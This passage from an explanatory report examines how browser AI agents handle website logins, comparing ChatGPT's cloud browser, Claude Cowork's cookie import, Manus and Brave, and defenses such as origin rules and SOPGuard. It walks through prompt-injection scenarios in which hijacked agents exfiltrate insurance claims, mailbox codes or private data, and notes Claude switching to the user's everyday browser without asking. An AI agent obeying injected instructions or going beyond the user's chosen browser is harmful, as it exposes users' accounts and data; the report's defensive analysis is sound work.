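On this estimate, about half of the requests would have failed without a login. The websites people used are consistent with this. Google Docs and its sister products accounted for 12% of requests, email for 11% and LinkedIn for 9%. Together with messaging services, three course platforms, Canva and Notion, they made up 43%, and most of these sites offer little to a visitor without an account. If every request in the "unclear" row also needed a login, the share that failed would rise to 67%. A fair range is therefore two-fifths to two-thirds.

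The ban on payments would have mattered much less than the ban on logins. Only 9.5% of requests about flights and transport and 5.5% of those about lodging included a booking. Yang and colleagues list only tasks that occur in at least 5% of a category's requests, and purchases fell below that cutoff among requests about goods. People mostly asked the agent to search and compare. They may have preferred to pay themselves, or may not yet have trusted the agent with their money.

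Connected apps could restore some of the tasks an agent loses when it cannot sign in. Email, calendars, documents and spreadsheets made up 18% of all requests, and an agent could handle many of them through an app instead of a website. Some requests in the study already worked this way, because Yang and colleagues counted actions in connected email and calendar services as well as in the browser. But connecting these apps gives up much of the protection gained by withholding logins.

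The estimate has other weaknesses. Some coursework needs no login if the user pastes the question into the chat, and some social media posts are public. The classifier agreed with human labels on these narrower categories 83% of the time. Comet's early users were also unusual. Of those who used the agent, 28% worked in digital technology, and Perplexity had been promoting the browser on university campuses, which may have inflated the share of coursework. The study left out company accounts, whose users would probably have asked for even more tasks that require a login.

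A more basic problem is that people ask for what a product can do. Comet worked in a browser where its users were signed in, so they asked it to sort their email. Users of a browser limited to public pages would soon stop asking for such tasks, and its records would show fewer failures even though it was no more useful. Little other evidence exists to settle the question. *How are AI agents used?*, a March 2026 study, states that there is limited evidence about which environments agents access, and the study itself covers the tools that developers build for agents rather than users' requests.

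People seem to move towards tasks that need accounts as they gain experience. Users' requests overall included less travel and media, and more productivity, learning and job-related work, than their first requests did. A company that starts with a browser agent limited to public pages can therefore expect its regular users to want logins more than its new users do.

### What benchmarks leave out

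Readers can learn little from published test scores about tasks that need an account. Two widely used benchmarks, WebVoyager (643 tasks on 15 sites) and Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks on 136 sites), test agents on live websites. *WebHarbor* (2026) compares such benchmarks and lists neither as requiring the agent to log in. Benchmark designers have practical reasons to avoid logins, since they would have to create and maintain accounts on dozens of commercial websites, and each run could change the state of those accounts for the next.

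Leaving out these tasks makes a logged-out agent look more useful than it is. *WebHarbor* gives a WebVoyager score of 90.6% for GPT-5, a 2025 model. If half of what users want requires a login, a logged-out agent with that success rate on public pages would complete

0.5 × 90.6% ≈ 45%

of their requests. The benchmark score is a fair measure of how well the agent handles public pages, but users will experience something closer to the second figure.

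*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites in which the agent must submit something, such as an order or a job application. It blocks the final request so that nothing is really ordered. It leaves out some common obstacles by excluding tasks that require a code sent to a phone, a government ID check or a paid subscription. In spring 2026, the best of eight models completed 33.3% of the tasks. Newer models have since replaced that model, and many of the failures were unrelated to logins. Agents often reached the final confirmation and did not press the button.

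*WebHarbor* rebuilds 153 websites as working copies, so agents don't need real accounts. Of its 3,518 tasks, 31.8% require the agent to log in. GPT-6 Astra passed about 95% of a 306-task test set when another AI model judged the results, and 83% to 87% when scripts checked them. In a separate experiment, four small models had to log in with a username and password given in the task instead of starting signed in, and their success rates fell by only 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points. Current agents can evidently use a login form. A logged-out agent fails at these tasks because it has no account to use, so a better model would fail too.

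### Sites that block automated browsers

A website can also block an agent from a page that any person could open without a login. Sites do this to stop automated copying of their content and to keep criminals from trying lists of stolen passwords. Some present a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, while others refuse to show the page.

*Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) measured how often websites block automated browsers by visiting 10,000 popular sites with each of four browser setups. Chromium in headless mode (without a visible window) was blocked on 15% of sites, compared with 7% for the other setups. The researchers attributed 82% of all blocks to bot detection. The rates were highest among sites that use Cloudflare (37%) and Akamai (26%), two companies that deliver web pages and filter traffic for site owners.

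None of the setups had an account, so missing credentials can't explain the difference between them. In a further experiment, Gundelach and colleagues found that headers, the short description of itself that a browser sends with each request, were alone responsible for 75% of the blocks that affected only headless Chromium. The tests used research crawlers, so the exact rates may not carry over to AI agents.

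Sites may also block a cloud browser because of its IP address. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes blocking by IP address reputation, in which a site refuses addresses it associates with earlier suspicious behaviour. Many users' agents may share the provider's addresses, so one user's task might fail because of what other agents did. Cloudflare, which 22.7% of websites used in May 2026, also offers site owners a setting that blocks known AI crawlers.

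These blocks affect benchmarks too. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, which leaves out websites with strong bot protection. Even so, bot detection stopped about 38% of its tasks when the *WebHarbor* team ran them. This is much higher than the rates for single page visits, perhaps because a task involves many pages and actions, any of which can trigger a check.

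Researchers often exclude blocked tasks from their scores. *Back to Basics* (2026) cut WebVoyager from 643 tasks to 536 by removing outdated tasks and those that no agent could complete from the researchers' network. One agent's success rate rose from 60.3% to 69.2%. Excluding blocked tasks is reasonable when comparing models, but those tasks still fail for users. For Online-Mind2Web, the researchers removed nine sites that blocked their network, but did not count a CAPTCHA at a login or sign-up page as a block, because the task might not need an account.

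The two obstacles have different remedies. Signing in gives the agent access to the user's utility account, but it doesn't change the browser's headers or IP address. OpenAI warns that a site may block the cloud browser even with sign-in, and even if the site works normally in the user's own browser. Website operators can choose to let the cloud browser in. Until they do, OpenAI advises users to try another website or open the page themselves.

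## How sign-in was added to ChatGPT's cloud browser

OpenAI lifted its ban on website logins on 25 August 2026, less than seven weeks after it launched ChatGPT Work. The agent, which in July had to stop at login pages, can now ask the user to sign in and then continue the task. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) says the feature works on "some websites" and is limited to Plus and Pro subscribers.

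### What OpenAI said about the change

The release notes give one reason for the change, which is that users can "hand off a task and step away while it keeps working". They don't explain why the first version lacked sign-in or what happened in the meantime. In July, OpenAI had described the restriction as applying "at launch", which suggests it was never meant to be permanent.

OpenAI's earlier remote agents had also let users sign in. Operator users could do so in takeover mode, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) said that Operator's successor would prompt users to log in securely. The browser limited to public pages was therefore a brief exception among the company's remote agents.

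The tasks that OpenAI suggested in August show what it expected people to want:

- choosing a utility plan for a new apartment and signing up for it;
- booking an appointment at a DMV, the US state office that issues driving licences, or filling in passport renewal forms;
- checking the cost of X-rays and blood tests through an insurer's website;
- finding people who fit a job description and are open to work.

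The current help page adds bookkeeping, such as reconciling invoices. Such examples are promotional rather than usage data, but they fit the estimate from Comet's records that about half of the tasks people give a browser agent need an account.

An agent is unlikely to encounter an injection on an insurer's website, because the insurer writes most of the text there. Comparing the profiles of 50 job candidates is riskier, because strangers wrote them and the agent reads them while signed in to an account that can probably send messages in the user's name.

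### Signing in, step by step

OpenAI describes the procedure as follows:

1. The agent reaches a supported sign-in page and pauses.
2. A second model checks the request, and the place where the user's details will go, for signs of phishing or deception.
3. ChatGPT shows the user a secure form, along with the website's address and a preview. The user can also inspect the live page.
4. The user enters a username and password, and a security code if the site asks for one.
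5. The form sends these directly to the remote browser. The model doesn't see the username or password, and ChatGPT doesn't store them.
6. The agent resumes the task in the signed-in session.
7. The session remains available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

The second model addresses the weakness Guardio found in Comet, which helped its user log in to a fake bank page. OpenAI does not say on its help page how often the check catches such pages, and it tells users to look at the address themselves.

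The session belongs to the cloud browser, whichever device the user signs in from. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that John Voorhees signed in to two sites on an iPhone and could then use both from a Mac.

### A hidden password and an open session

Because the password is hidden from the model, an injection can't make the agent reveal it. The attacker therefore can't use it to log in from another computer or try it on other sites where the user has the same one. Some websites ask for the password again before changing an email address or closing an account, and a hijacked agent couldn't enter it without the user's help.

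Once the user has signed in, the session cookie is enough to open the account, so a hijacked agent can read whatever the user could read there. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* makes this point under the heading "The password is not the problem" and adds that the cookie also works without the second factor. The security code protects only the sign-in, and the session continues afterwards.

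Suppose Daniel signs in to his health insurer's website on Monday so that the agent can check the price of an X-ray. On Thursday he asks it to compare broadband providers and approves several comparison sites, one of which belongs to a fraudster. A hidden instruction on that site hijacks the agent. Daniel is still signed in to the insurer, so the agent can open his past claims, return to the fraudster's site and type them into its search box. A current model would probably ignore the instruction, and OpenAI's checks for leaked data might stop the agent from submitting the claims. If both safeguards fail, the secure form doesn't protect Daniel's claims, because the attack doesn't use his password.

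In December 2025 OpenAI had advised Atlas users to limit the agent to the sites a task required. Daniel's first day with the cloud browser fits this advice, because he signs in only to his insurer. But the browser keeps that session for later tasks, so the agent also has access to his insurance account during the broadband search, which doesn't need it.

An attacker who obtained the session cookie could also use the account from another computer, perhaps after the agent's task had ended. In a test on his own public blog, Willison found that ChatGPT Work could run JavaScript on the pages its browser loaded. OpenAI had not allowed the Atlas agent to do this. If it also works on signed-in pages, a hijacked agent could read the session cookies of any site that fails to hide them from scripts. Careful sites do hide them, so an attacker is more likely to have the agent act in the signed-in browser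 than to steal the cookie.

### Other limits on the damage

Users can control which websites the cloud browser opens. The setting has three levels:

- **Always ask**, the default, requires the user's permission for each new website.
- **Auto approve** lets ChatGPT review the address and ask the user only if it seems unsafe.
- **Always allow** permits every website, and OpenAI advises against it.

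The default setting can stop a hijacked agent from sending stolen data to an unfamiliar site if the user reads the request and refuses. It protects the accounts themselves less, because ChatGPT asks only about new websites and would presumably not ask again about the insurer that Daniel approved on Monday. Users can block individual websites, which overrides the general setting. Daniel could block the insurer's site after getting a price, but he would have to remember.

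ChatGPT also asks for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or similar commitment, such as making a payment. Allowing a website doesn't remove this step. OpenAI states in the release notes that ChatGPT will "always ask", but on the help page it says only that it designed ChatGPT to do so. In OpenAI's tests, Operator had sometimes failed to ask.

Confirmation doesn't cover reading, and Rehberger exploited this gap in Operator. A user who reviews every payment could still have medical records or a customer list stolen.

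Finally, the user can clear the browser's data for one site or all sites, which signs the agent out. Like blocking a site, this protects the account even if nobody notices an attack. The user then has to sign in again for the next task, often with another security code, so people who use a site regularly have a reason not to clear the data.

### Comparison with the everyday browser

An agent in the cloud browser still has access to much less than one in the user's everyday browser. The cloud browser has its own cookies and does not use the personal browser's open tabs, history, saved passwords, extensions or logins. If the user has signed in only to a utility company there, a prompt injection could compromise that account but not the bank account and mailbox open on their laptop.

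According to another OpenAI help page, the company also offers a Chrome extension that lets ChatGPT use the user's existing Chrome profile, with its cookies and signed-in sessions, while the browser built into the desktop app keeps separate data. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* that ChatGPT's Work mode can send messages, complete forms and download files in the user's open tabs.

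| Where ChatGPT works | Logins it can use | With the user's computer off |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud browser | Those the user has added there | Keeps working |
| Browser in the desktop app | Those the user has added there | Stops |
| Chrome extension | Those already in the user's Chrome profile | Stops |

The difference in logins shrinks as the user adds accounts to the cloud browser. Suppose someone signs in to a new website every two weeks and each session lasts 12 weeks. Once the oldest sessions start to expire, the browser will hold about

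12 ÷ 2 = 6

open sessions at any time. If the user clears each one after a day, the average falls to 1 ÷ 14, or about 0.07, and on most days a hijacked agent would find no account at all. These numbers are invented, and some sites renew a session every time the user returns, so it might never expire.

Which sessions the agent has also matters more than how many. Access to a single mailbox could expose many other accounts through password resets, as Zenity showed in its attack on Claude in Chrome.

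#### Tasks that run while the user is away

The cloud browser keeps working after the user turns off their computer and phone, whereas an agent running on a laptop stops when the laptop is closed. The cloud browser pauses if it needs the user to sign in or confirm something. But if an injection makes it read an account where the user is already signed in, it may not need to pause, and the user won't be there to see it open the wrong page.

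On the day it added sign-in, OpenAI also let Plus and Pro users create tasks that start when something happens in a connected app, such as a new Gmail message or a change to a pull request on GitHub. A stranger can cause either event. If a user asks ChatGPT to handle each new customer email, an attacker can send a malicious one while the user is asleep and have the agent read it within minutes. The release notes do not specify whether these tasks can use the signed-in browser, but it is plausible because they run in ChatGPT Work, where ChatGPT normally decides when to use the browser. Any action that requires approval would still wait for the user.

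### How reviewers received it

The News International's *ChatGPT Work can log into websites to complete tasks for you* (2026) welcomed the change, calling the login screen one of the biggest roadblocks to "genuinely useful automation". Voorhees, who spends a lot of time signing in to websites to look at analytics and check whether podcast sponsors have booked, thought an agent that could collect and analyse such data was "fantastic".

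Logging in was harder than the announcement implied. Voorhees couldn't get the feature to work in Safari on a Mac. Some websites blocked the login. On others he had to take over the browser by hand, but the controls froze or the login panel never appeared. The feature worked better on an iPhone. He logged in to Apple's affiliate dashboard after solving several CAPTCHAs himself, and the agent then retrieved the data he wanted. He concluded that the idea was better than its implementation.

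Reece (2026), a software developer, found it "remarkable this works at all" but hoped OpenAI would make the split between local AI and the cloud less confusing. The confusion also affects security, because the cloud browser and the Chrome extension can perform the same task with very different logins, and a user who can't tell which one is running doesn't know what a prompt injection could reach.

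Notebookcheck was more critical. It accepted OpenAI's assurances about passwords and welcomed the separation from the user's own browser, but objected that the session now runs on a machine the user cannot see. It also noted that researchers had demonstrated attacks on several AI browsers that month. The cloud browser was not among them, but sign-in gave it the access to users' accounts that made those attacks dangerous. This describes the risk fairly, but is not evidence that anyone had exploited it.

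### Saved logins and payments

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI made it easier for dots, ChatGPT assistants that keep working between conversations and use the cloud browser, to sign in to websites. Once the user approves, a dot can now use a login saved in ChatGPT's password manager, in 1Password or on the user's phone. The user approves the login once, not on every visit, because the dot stays signed in until the session expires (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026). Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended dots the same day from Pro subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost.

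1Password promotes its service with the line "Give AI Agents access, not your passwords". This is accurate, but a hijacked agent would exploit the access. OpenAI bars a dot from taking some actions. According to Xcelcor, the user has to take over to change a password or transfer money. That is stricter than asking the user to confirm, but it doesn't stop the dot from reading a bank statement.

A password manager could make short sessions more practical, since approving a saved login takes less effort than typing a password. But the work OpenAI proposes for dots favors longer sessions. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants with "ongoing responsibilities", such as noticing an unexpected rise in an internet bill or watching apartment websites for suitable listings. If a dot has to check an account every week, the user will probably leave it signed in.

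OpenAI treats payments differently from logins. In November it introduced a wallet for its agents, which hides the user's card details and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), requires a security check for every purchase. If a user approves a sweater on Monday, a hijacked agent would still need another check to buy a television on Thursday. Under a comparable rule for logins, ChatGPT would ask Daniel before letting the broadband task use his insurer session, even though he had signed in three days earlier.

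The wallet also can't control a card the user has already saved with a shop. An agent signed in to that shop might be able to charge the card, and the main obstacle would be ChatGPT's ordinary request for confirmation. Zenity's Amazon attack on Atlas had bypassed an outright block on the purchase button.

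## Separate browsers that import the user's logins

An agent with its own browser starts out without being signed in to any accounts. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, users then add accounts one at a time through a login form. Other products give the agent access faster, either by copying the user's logins into its browser all at once or by letting it return to the browser where the user is already signed in.

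### Importing cookies into Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's tool for handing longer jobs to Claude, such as collecting a month's invoices from a supplier's website. Until August 2026, Claude could operate websites in Cowork only through Claude in Chrome, an extension that works in the user's own browser and that Anthropic calls "still risky". Anthropic then built a browser into the desktop app. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes the new browser as "Claude's browser, not yours", with no access to the user's tabs, bookmarks or passwords.

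Claude Cowork's in-app browser runs on the user's computer and stops when the user closes the app. MacStories' *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork* calls it a hybrid of OpenAI's desktop and cloud browsers.

The first time it opens, the browser offers to keep the user signed in to their sites. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, a help page, explains what happens next:

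1. The user clicks "Import cookies" and chooses a browser to copy from.
2. A list of sites appears, with every site selected. Banking, email and sign-in provider sites have labels and come first. (A sign-in provider is a service such as Google, whose account people also use to log in to other websites.)
3. The user clears the boxes of any sites they don't want to import, and confirms.

On macOS and Linux, users can import logins from Chrome, Edge, Brave, Chromium or Firefox. On Windows they can import only from Firefox, so Chrome and Edge users there have to sign in to each site by hand.

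Most websites will then open already signed in, with no password or security code required. Claude also keeps the logins and can use them in later Cowork sessions on the same computer.

Even after the user imports a login for a site, Claude asks for permission before it acts there for the first time. Anthropic also blocks some high-risk sites and checks each action against the user's request. Claude in Chrome has the same safeguards.

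### Banks and mailboxes on the import screen

Anthropic originally left the most sensitive sites out of the import. On 26 August 2026, its help page said that banking, email and single sign-on sites "stay unchecked by default", and eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* reported the same. Anthropic later reversed this default, and the current help page gives no reason. The launch announcement still says these sites are left out unless the user includes them, so someone who relies on it could import their bank login without meaning to.

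The new default also conflicts with Anthropic's help page, which strongly advises against using either browser for sensitive information, such as financial accounts, medical information or other people's personal data. A user who accepts the list as it stands gives Claude a logged-in session at their bank. A hospital's patient website is easier to overlook, because health sites are not among the labelled categories. The warning about other people's data covers almost any mailbox or customer database, yet the launch announcement suggests using Claude in Chrome to work through an inbox or update customer records.

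The current screen's labels put the riskiest sites where the user is most likely to see them. Anthropic could keep those labels but leave the boxes beside them empty. Someone who has chosen to import logins presumably wants the agent's websites to work, and leaving out the sign-in provider could mean more login pages later. But a user who wants their mailbox included would need only one extra click, and forgetting to clear a box can do much more harm than that.

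Companies can turn off the import. On 5 October, Anthropic's *Set up browser use in Claude Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans* listed no such setting, but Anthropic has since added one. Import is on by default, except in organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Turning it off blocks further imports, but employees can still sign in to sites directly. Cookies they have already imported stay until they expire or the employee clears them, so turning off the import doesn't remove any logins the agent can already use.

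### Back to the everyday browser

In May 2026, OpenAI told users of Codex, its coding product, that the browser built into the company's desktop app did not support signed-in pages or cookies (*In-app browser*). OpenAI announced login support in July.

OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says users can now sign in within that browser. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* warns that someone already signed in to a site in Chrome may have to sign in again. Neither page describes a cookie import like the one in Cowork.

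ChatGPT may instead suggest moving the task to Chrome, where an extension can use the user's existing session. The suggestion is helpful, but it makes the riskier choice the easier one. To have the agent update one customer record, a user can type a password and perhaps a security code, which adds one account to the agent's browser. If they accept the suggestion, they don't have to type anything, but the agent works in a browser that is also signed in to their mailbox and bank.

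OpenAI limits the extension with permission prompts. According to *Codex Chrome extension*, the agent asks before it interacts with each new website, and the user can allow the site for the current chat, allow it always, or refuse. The agent must also ask each time before using the browsing history, which can include internal company addresses and activity from the user's other devices. If an injection on a customer's page sends the agent to Gmail, the user should see a request to open Gmail, unless they have chosen to always allow Gmail or have switched off the prompts.

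Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Codex to Google Chrome* reports that OpenAI released the extension after finding that its customers' most common workflows took place in a web browser. The company told Thurrott that the extension opened up "more practical work" in customer databases, dashboards and documents, most of which need a login.

In Cowork, Claude can switch from the built-in browser to the user's everyday browser without waiting for the user's approval. This can happen when a user has chosen the built-in browser, also has the Chrome extension installed, and starts a task from their phone while the desktop app is closed. The built-in browser can't run then, so Claude tells the user and continues in Chrome, with whatever accounts are signed in there. It asks first only if the user requested a particular browser by name. Claude still needs permission for each new site, but the user loses the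 protection of a separate browser.

#### Manus and its extension

Manus, an AI agent launched in March 2025, worked only in a cloud browser until that November, when the company added Manus Browser Operator, an extension that works in the user's own Chrome or Edge. Manus said the cloud browser remained ideal for most tasks, but that the local one had an advantage for research subscriptions and customer databases: "Your credentials are already trusted. Your IP is already recognized."

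Manus' browser extension lets its agent use the user's accounts and makes websites less likely to block the agent. The current documentation, *Browser Operator*, recommends the extension for sites where the user is logged in and the isolated cloud browser for other tasks. Users authorise each session and can stop the agent by closing its tab.

The security company Mindgard examined the extension a week after its release. Mindgard's *Manus Rubra* (2025) objects that the user's consent lasts for the whole conversation, does not specify websites and cannot be narrowed. The researchers also used the extension to read an arbitrary website's cookies and upload them to a remote address.

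Mindgard's researchers, who described their post as a quick write-up, gave the commands themselves. Their test therefore shows what the extension could do, not that a malicious web page could make it do so. But they traced the danger to a combination of permissions, chiefly access to Chrome's debugger, to cookies and to every website. OpenAI's extension may also request access to the debugger and to data on all websites. The clearest difference between the two products is that OpenAI's agent asks about each new site.

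### Brave's isolated profile

Brave, which makes a privacy-focused browser, keeps its agent further from the user's accounts. When someone turns on its AI browsing feature, the browser creates a new profile that shares no cookies, logins or other site data with the regular one. Brave says many users are signed in to a bank or mailbox in their main profile, and the separation limits the harm if the other defences fail. The feature has been open for testing in all versions of the browser since May 2026, but users have to switch on an experimental setting first.

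The profile can probably hold logins of its own. Brave says on its help page that the profile has its own "logged-in state" and remains available after the user closes the window. Brave doesn't explicitly say whether users may sign in there, but its profiles ordinarily allow it. The tasks Brave suggests, such as comparing headphones or checking promo codes, mostly need no account, and it tells users to avoid sensitive tasks. Neither page describes a way to import logins.

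Some information can still reach the agent's separate profile, because users can let the agent draw on the memories of Leo, Brave's AI assistant. These may include their preferences and past research. An attacker could therefore use prompt injection to try to extract those memories even if the profile has no logins. Brave does bar the agent from pages that don't use HTTPS encryption, which would keep it away from the settings pages of many home routers.

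Brave decided against asking for permission at every new site because, in its experience, repeated prompts with little context teach people to ignore warnings. Instead, a second model compares the agent's actions with the user's request, and Brave prompts the user only when that model finds something suspicious. Warning fatigue is also a reasonable criticism of Anthropic's and OpenAI's permission prompts, but their agents have access to real accounts, and a prompt that users often approve without checking still stops some attacks. Brave can more easily omit these prompts because its agent starts without access to the user's accounts, so an attacker initially has nothing to steal from them.

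### How the accounts return

The table compares the ways in which an agent that started without logins can get them back.

| Route | Who starts it | What the agent gets by default | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing in during a task | The agent asks at a login page, or the user opens the site | One account, which stays signed in | Clear the site's cookies or sign out |
| Importing cookies | The app offers, and the user confirms | In Cowork, every site on the list, including banks and mailboxes | Clear the browsing data, or wait for the sessions to expire |
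| Switching to the everyday browser | The user chooses it, ChatGPT suggests it, or Claude falls back on it | Every account signed in there, with a prompt for each new site (Claude, ChatGPT) or one approval per session (Manus) | Close the agent's tab, withdraw permissions or remove the extension |

Signing in during a task is slow, which protects the user because they have to think about one account when they know why the agent needs it. With an import, the user decides about dozens of accounts before giving the agent any work that involves them.

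An import is also harder to reverse cleanly, because it copies the cookies and leaves the same session open in two browsers. If the user clears the agent's copy, their own browser stays signed in, but anyone who had already stolen the cookie could keep using it until the session ended. Signing out on the website usually makes the server cancel the session ID, which logs the user out of both browsers.

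Switching the agent to the user's everyday browser leaves no extra logins to remove afterward, but it gives the agent the most access during the task. The agent may be able to use extensions, such as an unlocked password manager, and accounts that the user logged in to that morning. An import copies only the sessions that exist at the time, and these gradually expire. Even a user who imports everything into Cowork's browser therefore exposes somewhat less than one who runs Claude in Chrome.

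### Five sites or all of them

A user who imports five of their 60 logins withholds more than 90% of their accounts, but the benefit depends on which five they import. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hijacked agent could cost the user $2,000 through their mailbox, $1,000 through their bank and $20 through each of the 58 other sites. The mailbox has the highest figure because an attacker can use it to get into other accounts.

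| Logins imported | Possible loss | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary sites | $100 | 2% |
| The mailbox and four ordinary sites | $2,080 | 50% |
| Everything except the bank and mailbox | $1,160 | 28% |
| Everything | $4,160 | 100% |

The first user is far better protected than someone who shares everything. The second user also imported only five logins but lost half of the protection. The last two rows roughly match Anthropic's original and current defaults, for a user who clicks through the screen without changing anything.

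Brave's researchers demonstrated an attack on Perplexity's Comet that shows the danger of including a mailbox among the imported logins. Willison recounts that a malicious Reddit post could make the agent start an account recovery and fetch the code from an open Gmail session.

Importing the login for a sign-in provider can undo a careful selection in a similar way. If one of the five imported logins is the user's Google account, a hijacked agent may be able to use "Sign in with Google" to get into accounts on other websites that the user left out. The agent would still need permission to act on each new site, and some sites would require a further check. Even so, a user who meant to share five accounts might have given the agent access to 20.

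Which logins the user imports also affects how often the agent encounters prompt injections, since a LinkedIn account contains messages from strangers and a newspaper subscription mostly does not.

For someone who needs only five sites, signing in to each one directly is safer than importing logins. It takes a few minutes and avoids including other accounts by mistake, and the user can usually end those sessions without being logged out of their own browser. Importing through Cowork would require the same person to clear 55 boxes in its list, unless the screen offers a shortcut that Anthropic's instructions don't mention. A company can make direct sign-in the only option by turning off both the cookie import and Claude in Chrome. If it turns off only the import, employees who have the extension can still let Claude use every account in their everyday browser.

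## Signing in with narrower access

An agent that checks a gas bill needs only one account, and the user's other logins only add risk. The simplest way to keep those logins from the agent is to create a new browser profile, sign in to the gas company there and run the agent in it. A hijacked agent can then reach only the gas account. A new profile protects much less if its one login is a mailbox or a Google account, because these can give access to other accounts.

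### When one site supplies the whole attack

A single website can contain the private data, the attacker's text and a way to send data out. Trail of Bits' Instagram attack began with a direct message. The agent could then send the stolen data to an outside address or, if it had a tool for using the page, through Instagram's own chat. Neither a profile signed in only to Instagram nor a rule that kept the agent on Instagram would have prevented this.

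Trail of Bits warns that any site showing content from other users has the same weakness, including X, Slack, LinkedIn, Reddit, GitHub and Wikipedia. A gas company writes most of the text on its own account pages, so a one-site profile protects the user much better there than on Instagram.

### A rule for moving between sites

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. An origin is the combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port in a web address, so www.example.com and example.com count as two origins. The browser would list the origin of every page and attachment that the agent loads during a chat, counting each file as an origin of its own. The list would then determine where the agent may send requests:

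- **No origins:** anywhere.
- **One origin:** only to that origin.
- **Several origins:** nowhere, because the browser can't tell which of them influenced the model.

Under this rule, an agent that had read a malicious page could not then open the user's mailbox. The rule would hold even if the injection fooled the model completely, because the browser would enforce it. But it would still let the Instagram attack send data through Instagram's chat.

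The rule would also block a lot of ordinary browsing. An agent comparing the price of a drill could open the first shop but not the second. Trail of Bits would treat a web search as a source with several origins and allow it only at the start of a chat. On a literal reading, the agent could search but not open any of the results. Many services also put their login and account pages on different hosts, and the rule would stop the agent from moving between them. Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term idea that needs more research and careful design.

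### Chrome's origin limits

Google's design for Chrome lets the agent use several sites when a task requires them. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) gives the example of collecting ingredients on one site and filling a shopping cart on another. For each task, the browser keeps two sets of origins. The agent may read pages from the read-only set, and may also click and type on pages from the read-writable set. Content from any other origin, such as an advertisement embedded in a page, never reaches the model.

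A separate gating function determines which origins are relevant to the task. It doesn't receive the content of web pages, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly. Chrome also requires web addresses written by the model to be known public ones, much as OpenAI does.

These limits would make it hard for a malicious recipe to send the agent to the user's bank. They would protect less against a malicious Instagram message, because Instagram has to be in the read-writable set for the agent to reply to anyone. In that case, the user depends on the agent itself, which Parker writes will "try to pause" before sending messages or making payments.

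It is unclear how much of this design Google has implemented. Parker acknowledged in December 2025 that the first version tracked only the read-writable set, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Chrome's agent could read embedded pages from other sites. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (August 2026) wrote that Google was extending Chrome's isolation of websites by limiting the agent to relevant origins, but did not mention the read-only set.

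In an undated snapshot of Chromium's public source code (Chromium, 2025), a general check on moves between origins is on by default, as is a prompt before sensitive sites. A further setting, which the code comments describe as confirming the agent's moves to new origins, is off by default. Google can change such settings remotely, so users may not get these defaults.

Limits on an agent's access matter more now that an agent can use a person's accounts. Sood (2026), in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*, reports that Google's Spark assistant can, with permission, use a person's signed-in accounts and saved credentials in Chrome. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* help page lists a coarser control for companies, policies that allow or block particular sites for the agent, but it also describes the agent as not yet available to managed users.

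### SOPGuard

Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which lets the agent visit any site but checks what it carries from one site to another. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the text with the page's origin. If the agent summarises that text or calculates something from it, the result gets the same label. Before the agent types anything into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels on the text with that page's origin. If any label differs, SOPGuard shows a pop-up listing the origins, and the user can approve or deny the transfer.

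For example, an agent might work out a user's average monthly spending from their bank's website. If the agent later followed an injection on Reddit and tried to post the figure in a comment, the figure would still carry the bank's label, and the user would see a prompt.

It is difficult to tell which earlier pages a new piece of text came from. Labelling everything with every site visited would produce constant false alarms, so SOPGuard uses the agent's own model to trace the sources. Wang and colleagues compared the results with human labels for text drawn from two to ten origins. With GPT-5.4 and o3, the overlap was at least 0.955, where 1 is a perfect match. The tracing is accurate, but the protection depends partly on a model that an attacker is trying to mislead.

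#### The tests

SOPBench, Wang and colleagues' test set, pairs ten kinds of private page, such as banking, email and pharmacy, with five kinds of page where an attacker can write: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are synthetic copies. In the main tests, the agent first completed a task involving private information, then an ordinary task on the second page, which contained an injected instruction to write that information down. The researchers counted a leak only if the text matched exactly.

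ChatGPT Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the information in 99 of 150 runs, including 29 of the 30 with Google Forms, where the attacker could control the whole form. The researchers saw no leaks when they removed the injections from these pages.

Wang and colleagues added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, and the leak rate fell to zero. They found no statistically significant differences in task completion across four sets of tasks with three models. GPT-5.4's score on the Mind2Web benchmark, for instance, went from 0.328 to 0.324. Tasks took 2% to 6% longer. But BrowserOS failed most of the tasks in the three general benchmarks even without SOPGuard, so these results are weak evidence of how much SOPGuard would reduce task completion for a more capable agent.

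Filtering out malicious pages would have been a poor substitute. Wang and colleagues also tested five injection detectors on the same kinds of page, and none caught most of the injections without flagging many clean pages.

### SPIDES and influence within a site

SOPGuard doesn't intervene when private data stays on the site it came from. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a mock social network, where a direct message told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. Because the address and the profile had the same origin, SOPGuard never prompted the user, and the address became public in all 25 runs.

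SOPGuard also interrupted a harmless task in all 25 runs. The user had asked the agent to check a discount on a loudspeaker against prices on another site, so the agent had to carry the product's name from one site to the other.

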